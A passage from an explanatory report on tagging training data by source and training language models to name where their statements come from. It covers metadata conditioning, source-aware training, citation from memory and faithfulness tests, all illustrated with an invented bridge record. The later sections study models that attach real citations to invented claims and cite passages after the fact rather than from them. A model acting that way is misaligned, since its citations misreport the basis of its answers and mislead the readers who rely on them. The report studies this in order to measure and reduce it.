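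Some definitions in the second stage had a third tag that the model had never seen. On the direct questions, the model did better with these than with definitions that had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result, which reversed when they merged the two stages into one. The experiment therefore clearly shows that the model treated the two familiar tags differently, but not that it gave the reliable one special trust.

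Word order also mattered, as the effect on direct questions disappeared if the name came before the alias. This matches a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" from "A is B". A tag on "Thomas Orrin designed the Harle Bridge" might therefore affect answers to "Who designed the Harle Bridge?" less than the same tag on "The designer of the Harle Bridge was Thomas Orrin".

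The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations while it answered a question about an alias, to test whether the probe could identify which tag the definition had carried. The probe did no better than chance when the definition used the usual order of tag, alias and name, but it succeeded when the alias came before the tag. A linear probe can miss information stored in another form, but the failure suggests that a tag can affect how much a student relies on a statement without leaving a record that the student could later report. If a developer wants the student to retain the tag, putting it after the subject might help ("Harle Bridge, sourced, opened in 1931").

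These tags marked whether a definition was true, in the sense of agreeing with other documents, and not where it came from. The model could learn which tag to rely on because the answers confirmed or contradicted the definitions. Nothing else in a dataset would confirm or contradict a claim about an obscure bridge, but a student could learn from claims about famous bridges instead. If the teacher's inventions about famous bridges were often wrong, the student might learn to discount statements tagged "invented", including those about bridges it doesn't know. If the inventions were mostly right, it would learn to rely on them. Its truth calibration might improve either way, but it would be learning how reliable the tagged statements are rather than where they came from.

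### Web addresses and quality scores in pretraining

Developers can also add tags when they train a model from scratch, and a web page's address can serve as the tag. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's name (such as en.wikipedia.org) before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary model's average score on ten benchmarks while using 33% less training data.

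Random strings worked just as well as site names, so the tags did not need to be meaningful. The model benefited from seeing which documents came from the same site. The site names also let a user request a kind of source. On a test of common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

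Later studies differ on which tags help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Full web addresses sped up training, but topic labels and a coarse quality score did not. A follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), *Beyond URLs*, used a quality score at least ten times finer. With either this score or the web address, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Using both together brought no lasting gain. The coarse score may have failed because it had only three levels.

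These results give little reason to expect faster learning from tagging distilled data as "sourced" or "invented", because such a tag has only two levels. A tag that named the passage behind each record would be much finer and would group records from the same passage, though it would not separate the date from the designer.

### When the tag is missing

Users seldom supply a tag. When Gao and colleagues tagged all the training data with site names, the model averaged 50.3 when tested without a tag, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. The average rose to 56.7 when the last 10% of the training text was untagged, and to 56.4 when the same amount of untagged text was mixed in throughout.

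Untagged training text does not always solve the problem. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues trained small models on strings from 32 artificial grammars. Half of the strings began with up to five tags showing which grammar had produced them, and the rest had no tags. The models then had to complete untagged strings. The table shows how often the result was grammatical.

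| Tags on the tagged strings | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

With short prompts, models trained on three or five tags failed almost completely. Probes showed that they could not identify which grammar applied, while a model trained without tags could. With longer prompts, the difference mostly disappeared. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found a weaker form of this effect in real text, where web addresses improved benchmark scores by 1.1 points when the prompt included five worked examples and by only 0.2 points when it included none.

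Higuchi and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the model's prediction into two parts:

π(y | x) = Σₜ π(t | x) · π(y | x, t)

Training on tagged text teaches the model π(y | x, t), what to write given the tag t, but gives it less practice at π(t | x), working out which tag applies. For the bridge data, π(t | x) is the chance that the answer to a question is sourced, which is what provenance calibration requires. An input tag supplies this information, so the student doesn't have to learn it. The risk that it won't is greatest for short prompts such as "Who designed the Harle Bridge?"

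Of these researchers, only Higuchi and colleagues measured calibration error directly. On untagged text, they found no significant difference between models trained with and without tags. They measured token probabilities on artificial strings, so their result is little evidence of whether a student can distinguish the facts that had a source from those that didn't. The web-address studies measured benchmark accuracy and training speed, and the translation studies measured translation quality, all of which could improve in a student that still claims a source for every statement.

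One way of strengthening a tag makes calibration worse. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi exaggerated the effect of a tag with

new probability ∝ π(y | x) · [π(y | x, t) / π(y | x)]^γ

where γ = 1 is an ordinary request and a larger value amplifies it. They point out that the result is no longer a faithful probability. In the bridge example, "Orrin" has a probability of 0.19 without a tag and 0.10 with the "sourced" tag. With γ = 1.5, and all other names counted together, it falls to about 0.07, although "Orrin" still makes up 10% of the sourced names. The student would write the suspicious name less often, but its probabilities would no longer match the data.

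The usual remedy for missing tags is a final period of untagged training. With distilled data, if the untagged records still contain invented statements, the student learns to mix them with sourced ones again. It would make more sense to use only sourced records in that period, as in the tag-less translation method. Even then, the student would learn to write as if it had a source whenever the user supplies no tag.

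### Wrong tags and the cost of tagging

Any automatic method will get some tags wrong. The accuracy of Rebuffel and colleagues' word labels gives a rough idea of the effect. If a dataset had 100 statements, 30 of them invented, a program that labelled statements as accurately as theirs labelled words would find about 18 of the inventions and wrongly flag about 4 sourced statements. It would tag the remaining 78 as "sourced", but about 12 of those, or 15%, would be invented. A student that learned the tags perfectly would repeat this error, which is still half the 30% error of a dataset that labels everything "extracted".

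A wrong tag does more damage when most of the other tags are right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often their two tags were accurate. When each was right half the time, the tags had no effect, and the model absorbed statements based on whether they agreed with the other documents. At 95% accuracy, it absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true statements with the unreliable one. If a good filter mistakenly tags a statement about an invented designer as reliable, the student could therefore learn it more firmly than it would from untagged data.

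Simple rules for assigning tags can also backfire. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* compared ways of tagging text as originally written in a language or translated into it. A trained classifier gave better results than two simple rules, one of which, based on sentence length, had the opposite of the intended effect. Having the teacher tag its own statements would take little extra work, but the word-pair experiment showed that models are poor at this kind of judgement.

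The amount of work tagging takes depends mostly on who or what makes the judgement. Using web addresses takes no extra computation. Filippova's two-model score requires training two extra models and running both over the dataset. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a short topic label for each document, which took about 1,500 hours of GPU time, roughly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. The labels worked no better than web addresses. Judging each statement against its passage would involve more text per judgement and several judgements per record.

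Much of this work may be unnecessary when the teacher copies most of its text. If Patel and colleagues kept the excerpt tags that their pipeline removes at the end, every long quotation would already have a source label, and a judge would have to check only the rest of each answer.

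## Training models to name their sources

The tags in the last set of experiments went into the model's input, so a user had to supply them. A developer could instead train the student to report where its statements came from. This can involve three abilities, and a model may have one without the others.

| Ability | What a student might write | What the student needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citing a document in the input | The bridge opened in 1931 (passage 2). | The passage, and a way to match statements to it |
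| Naming a training document from memory | The bridge opened in 1931 (*A History of Harle*). | A link in its weights between the fact and the document |
| Saying that an answer has no source | Thomas Orrin designed it (no source). | A way to recognise that support is missing |

Provenance calibration depends most on the ability to say that an answer has no source, and researchers have tested it least.

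### One answer from the passage, another from memory

*DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to give two answers to each question, one from a passage and one from memory. The model was the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an early Google language model. The questions were ones people had typed into Google, such as which country borders both Belarus and Romania.

| Passage in the input | Target answer from the passage | Target answer from memory |
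| --- | --- | --- |
| The original, which names Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| The same text with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| An empty or unrelated passage | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

With altered passages, the model's passage answer matched the alteration 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model trained only on original passages. With unrelated passages, the first model wrote "unanswerable" 99.5% of the time. A version trained without altered passages did so only 35.6% of the time, and otherwise gave the same answer under both headings. The conflicting examples therefore taught the model to distinguish the two answers.

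The answers that were supposed to come from the model's memory also depended on the passage. They were right 31.1% of the time with an empty passage, 44.7% with an altered one and 74.9% with the original. The model also tended to repeat answers from its fine-tuning data. On questions whose answers had not appeared in that data, its memory answers were right only 7.4% of the time with an empty passage.

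This format would suit the bridge record. A student could write "unanswerable" for the designer under the passage heading and "Thomas Orrin" under the memory heading, which would separate the invented name from the sourced date. But the unrelated passages were easy to spot, and one was about a Hindu epic. A passage about the Harle Bridge that omits the designer is harder to recognize as unhelpful, and Aharoni and colleagues recommend such near misses for future work. Their model also had to give a memory answer every time, so it could not respond with "I don't know."

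Later work has refined both parts. *UniKnow* (2025) estimates what a model knows by having it answer without a passage, and counts replies such as "unknown" or "not sure" as abstentions. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) objects to giving a model a conflicting passage and inferring from its answer which source it used. Its dataset, AttriWiki, pairs examples in which only the passage or only the model's memory can supply the answer. A signal inside the model may still mislead researchers. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that a signal can predict which source a model will follow, and altering it can change the answer, even if the unaltered model doesn't use that signal to choose.

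### Source-aware training

A closed-book student has no passage to cite, so it must have learned in training which document a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tested whether a model can learn this. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people, with facts such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams". Each document mixed facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. The document's identifier joined the first three letters of each person's surname, with the people in random order, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

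TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, was first trained on all the documents with their identifiers. It was then trained to answer questions and add the identifier, using only half of the documents. The test questions came from the other half, so the model had been trained on those facts and identifiers together but had not been trained to cite them.

How well the model cited its sources depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model rarely cited the right document on the test. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had linked the identifier to the whole document rather than to single facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, but it made the training text about 80% longer and worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text the most. Another method, which took less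 compute, kept one identifier at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before giving it. This model also cited reasonably well, but its answers were longer.

With an identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. Its top choice of document was also right for 47.3% of those correct answers, or about 42% of all questions.

Surnames in the identifiers could have helped the model guess. To check this, the researchers replaced them with random eight-digit numbers, and the model still chose the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. That is far above chance with 100,000 documents, so the model had learned real links between facts and documents.

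The model linked facts to their sources only when it saw each document with its sentences in several different orders. Copying individual facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. A dataset with one fixed record per passage would probably teach a student model the facts without teaching it where they came from.

Two choices in the test limit what it shows about invented statements. The researchers scored citations only when the answer was right, and they forced the model to choose an identifier that existed, with no option to say that there was no source. If the model had made up an employer for someone, it would have attached a real document to that answer too.

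### Citation from memory with real documents

Real documents are longer and less uniform than these biographies. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, using titles as identifiers. They compared two methods. Passive indexing puts the title at the end of each chunk of text. Active indexing adds model-written examples that give practice in both directions. Some are questions that name a document and ask about its facts, and others are answers that combine several documents and cite them.

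The table gives citation precision for the 7-billion-parameter model. For Wikipedia and web pages, precision is the share of citations whose document supports the claim, according to an automatic judge. For the other two, it is the share that match the one document the question was based on. GPT-4.1 had no special training and received three worked examples.

| Documents | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
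| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| New fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

GPT-4.1's answers about scientific papers scored 93.0% for accuracy, but it never cited the right paper. A model can therefore know a fact without knowing where it came from. Wikipedia is a partial exception because a model can often guess an article's title from its subject. An article on the Harle Bridge, for example, would probably be titled "Harle Bridge".

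Huang and colleagues tested for guessing with the fictional documents. They ranked all 6,822 titles by how similar each was in meaning to the question and answer. The right title came 208th on average. Precision was 55.9% in the group where the right title was easiest to guess and 40.0% in the hardest group, so guessing helped but cannot explain most of the correct citations. (These figures come from a model trained only on the fictional documents, which is why they are higher than the one in the table.)

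Repeating the identifier after every fact, which had worked for the biographies, was little better than passive indexing here. Extra passes through the data improved a passively indexed model from 27.0% to 74.6% at naming a document when shown its full text, but when the model saw only a question and its own answer, it fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing reached 95.2% and 54.2% on the same two tests. It added about seven times as much text as the original documents contained, and precision was still rising at sixteen times.

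Even the best model usually cited a source that did not support its claim. For web pages, the judge found this in about seven in ten citations. Every title was real, because the model could choose only from a list of known titles. This restriction prevents invented references, but it can make an unsupported claim look well sourced.

### Reporting which dataset an answer came from

A developer may need only the dataset, rather than the exact document. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, trained a model to add a dataset tag after its answer whenever the prompt begins with a special debug key. Without the key, it answers normally. Each training example appears in both forms, and the loss is

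L = loss(answer) + β · loss(answer and tag, given the debug key)

where β sets the weight of the tagged version.

A model trained with the tag after the answer learns π(t | x, y), how likely each tag is given the answer. Provenance calibration needs this probability, which a model doesn't learn from tags in the input. In the earlier example of a thousand county bridges, 63% of the "Orrin" answers were invented. If every record were tagged correctly, a student trained this way should learn to give "invented" a probability of about 0.63 after writing "Orrin".

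Mo and colleagues tested a different kind of tag on five datasets: questions about fictitious authors, medical conversations, common misconceptions, unsafe requests, and multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B on the first four with ordinary fine-tuning and on the last with reinforcement learning. On new questions, the models gave the right tag 95.9% and 95.7% of the time, averaged over the datasets.

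A separate one-billion-parameter classifier, given only the answers, did slightly better, with 98.0% and 98.6%. These datasets differ so much in subject and style that the main model may simply have recognised the topic. When the researchers turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, the main model still traced them well, while outside methods that compared only the answers failed. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had learned where its knowledge came from, but it was also given the question, which still revealed the topic.

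The researchers also tested the models on questions that needed two sources, after training them on questions that each had one source and one tag. They sampled ten responses per question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared among the ten. Llama succeeded on 99.6% of questions and Qwen on 99.8%. With almost no randomness in the sampling, Llama's rate fell to 82.1% because it often repeated the more likely tag. The scoring did not penalize extra wrong tags, so these rates do not measure how precise the reports were.

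Only 30.1% of Llama's answers and 21.3% of Qwen's were right in this test, yet both correct tags nearly always appeared. So the tags must often have identified sources relevant to the question even when the answer did not come from them. A student model could likewise connect the question "Who designed the Harle Bridge?" with a local history and then invent a name.

The method also tags a whole answer rather than each statement. If all the bridge records formed one dataset, "1931" and "Orrin" would carry the same tag, which would correctly name the dataset but not show which statement was sourced and which was invented. For the tags to show this, a developer would have to label the statements before training.

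### Tracing answers from outside the model

Outside tools can trace an answer without relying on the model's own report. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes between keeping the link to a source while a system produces an answer and looking afterwards for sources that justify it. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMOTRACE*, 2025) takes the second approach, comparing an answer with the full training data of an open language model, about 4.6 trillion tokens, in under five seconds on average.

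The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those least likely to occur by chance, which it estimates by multiplying the overall frequencies of their words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their words match the prompt and answer. In a test of an early version, a human expert gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3.

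A match proves that the words are in the training data, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer or as support for it. If a student writes "Thomas Orrin designed the Harle Bridge", the tool may find that exact sentence in the distilled dataset, but the bridge record is not evidence about the bridge, because the teacher made the sentence up. If the student paraphrases the sourced date, the tool may find nothing.

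Searching by meaning can handle paraphrases but may return a document that is on the right topic and doesn't contain the answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this with FakeWiki, a benchmark of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, which they added to the training data of nine language models. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed to answer the test questions. An anti-document for the Harle Bridge could be an almost identical article that leaves out the year the bridge opened.

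The best of eleven existing search methods put a correct document in its top ten results 37.3% of the time on average. A ranker the researchers trained partly on anti-documents reached 52.2%. With plainly worded questions, the rates were 55.7% and 77.2%, respectively. They fell to 12.0% and 17.7% when a question identified its subject only indirectly.

Even a perfect result would not prove that the document caused the answer. One way to define the effect of a document d is

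effect = log π(y | x, trained with d) − log π(y | x, trained without d)

If five records say that the bridge opened in 1931, all five match the answer, but removing any one may change almost nothing. A record about another bridge may contain no matching words and still make "Orrin" more likely by teaching the student to name a designer. FakeWiki cannot separate such effects because it also counts a paraphrase of the original article as a correct source. Li and colleagues describe a high-ranked document as evidence of support, not proof of cause. Retraining a model without each document in turn would measure the effect, but it is impractical at this scale, and gradient-based approximations also require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

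Proving that a distilled record caused a student's answer would not show whether the answer was sourced or invented. The bridge record could be the reason a student names Orrin, but to learn that the name was invented, someone would have to trace the record back to the teacher's passage. They could do this only if the developer had kept the passage.

### Do models use the documents they cite?

Models may learn citation as a style, adding a reference where one usually goes and choosing whichever document looks right. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose document supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose document also influenced it. A citation can be correct without being faithful if the model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

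Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to answer from documents with citations. After the model answered a question, they copied a short cited phrase from its answer to the end of another document. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model cited that document for the phrase. The model should not cite a document for a phrase such as "Emperor penguin" with no facts around it.

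In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of questions and added a control without the planted words. The table compares the results, with the control subtracted from the Qwen figures.

| Where the researchers planted the words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A relevant passage that the model had not cited | 57% | 2.9% to 14.8% |
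| A passage that it had cited for another claim | 55% | 10.6% to 19.7% |
| An unrelated passage | 12% | 2.1% to 10.8% |

The control matters most when the passage already had a citation. Qwen cited the passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time after planting. Without planting, it did so 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. The table is stricter and counts a citation only if it belongs to the same claim.

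For relevant passages without a citation, the control is zero by design, so it cannot explain why Qwen's rate was so much lower than Command R+'s. The studies also used different models, prompts and scoring. Wallat and colleagues scored only answers that repeated the planted phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan scored every answer. The results therefore don't show that the smaller model is more faithful.

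Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on one of the four sets of questions. The test would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing citations that follow planted words but have not tried it.

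The researchers also acknowledge another reading of their results. In one example, Qwen correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. Since the summary now contained those words, the model may have been following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test shows that adding matching words to a passage can lead the model to cite it, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

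A more direct test is to change the fact in the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. Aharoni and colleagues altered passages in this way, and their model's answer usually changed to match. A model can therefore take its answer from a passage and still choose its citation by matching words.

Style alone cannot explain how a model cites sources from memory, because an answer's style doesn't indicate the right eight-digit number. But in source-aware training the identifier comes after the answer, so the model might recall the fact and then separately recall a document that supports it. Such a citation can be correct but may not be faithful. Provenance calibration is an easier standard to meet, because it requires only that a source exists as often as the model claims.

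### Real citations on invented claims

A teacher can make the problem worse by citing its passage after every statement. It might write, "The bridge opened in 1931 (*A History of Harle*). Thomas Orrin designed it (*A History of Harle*)." The book exists and the teacher had it in context, but it doesn't mention a designer. A student that learns from this record will name Orrin as the designer and cite a real book, so a reader who only checks that the book exists won't catch the error.

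A test that checks only whether the student named the document behind a training record would count a citation as correct even if the document didn't support the statement. In the earlier dataset of 100 statements, 70 sourced and 30 invented, a student that always named the right document would score 100% on such a test, although 30% of its citations wouldn't support the statements they were attached to. Comparing each statement with the cited document would reveal these errors.

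The same fault could enter the data used to train models to cite. In *Cite Pretrain*, a language model wrote the practice answers that combine several documents, and Huang and colleagues removed the roughly 5% of examples with invalid titles. That filter cannot catch a real title attached to a claim that the document does not support.

A developer should therefore check each statement against the passage before keeping its citation, and replace unsupported citations with "no source". The training set would also need passages that do name a designer, or the student could learn to give "no source" for every question about designers.

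An open-book student could then apply the label to new passages by reading them. A closed-book student could probably memorise the label for many statements in its training data, since TinyLlama learned to match facts with random identifiers after seeing three versions of each document ten times. For a bridge absent from that data, it would have to rely on cues such as a familiar surname. A fair test would report its accuracy separately for bridges that were in the training data and bridges that were not.
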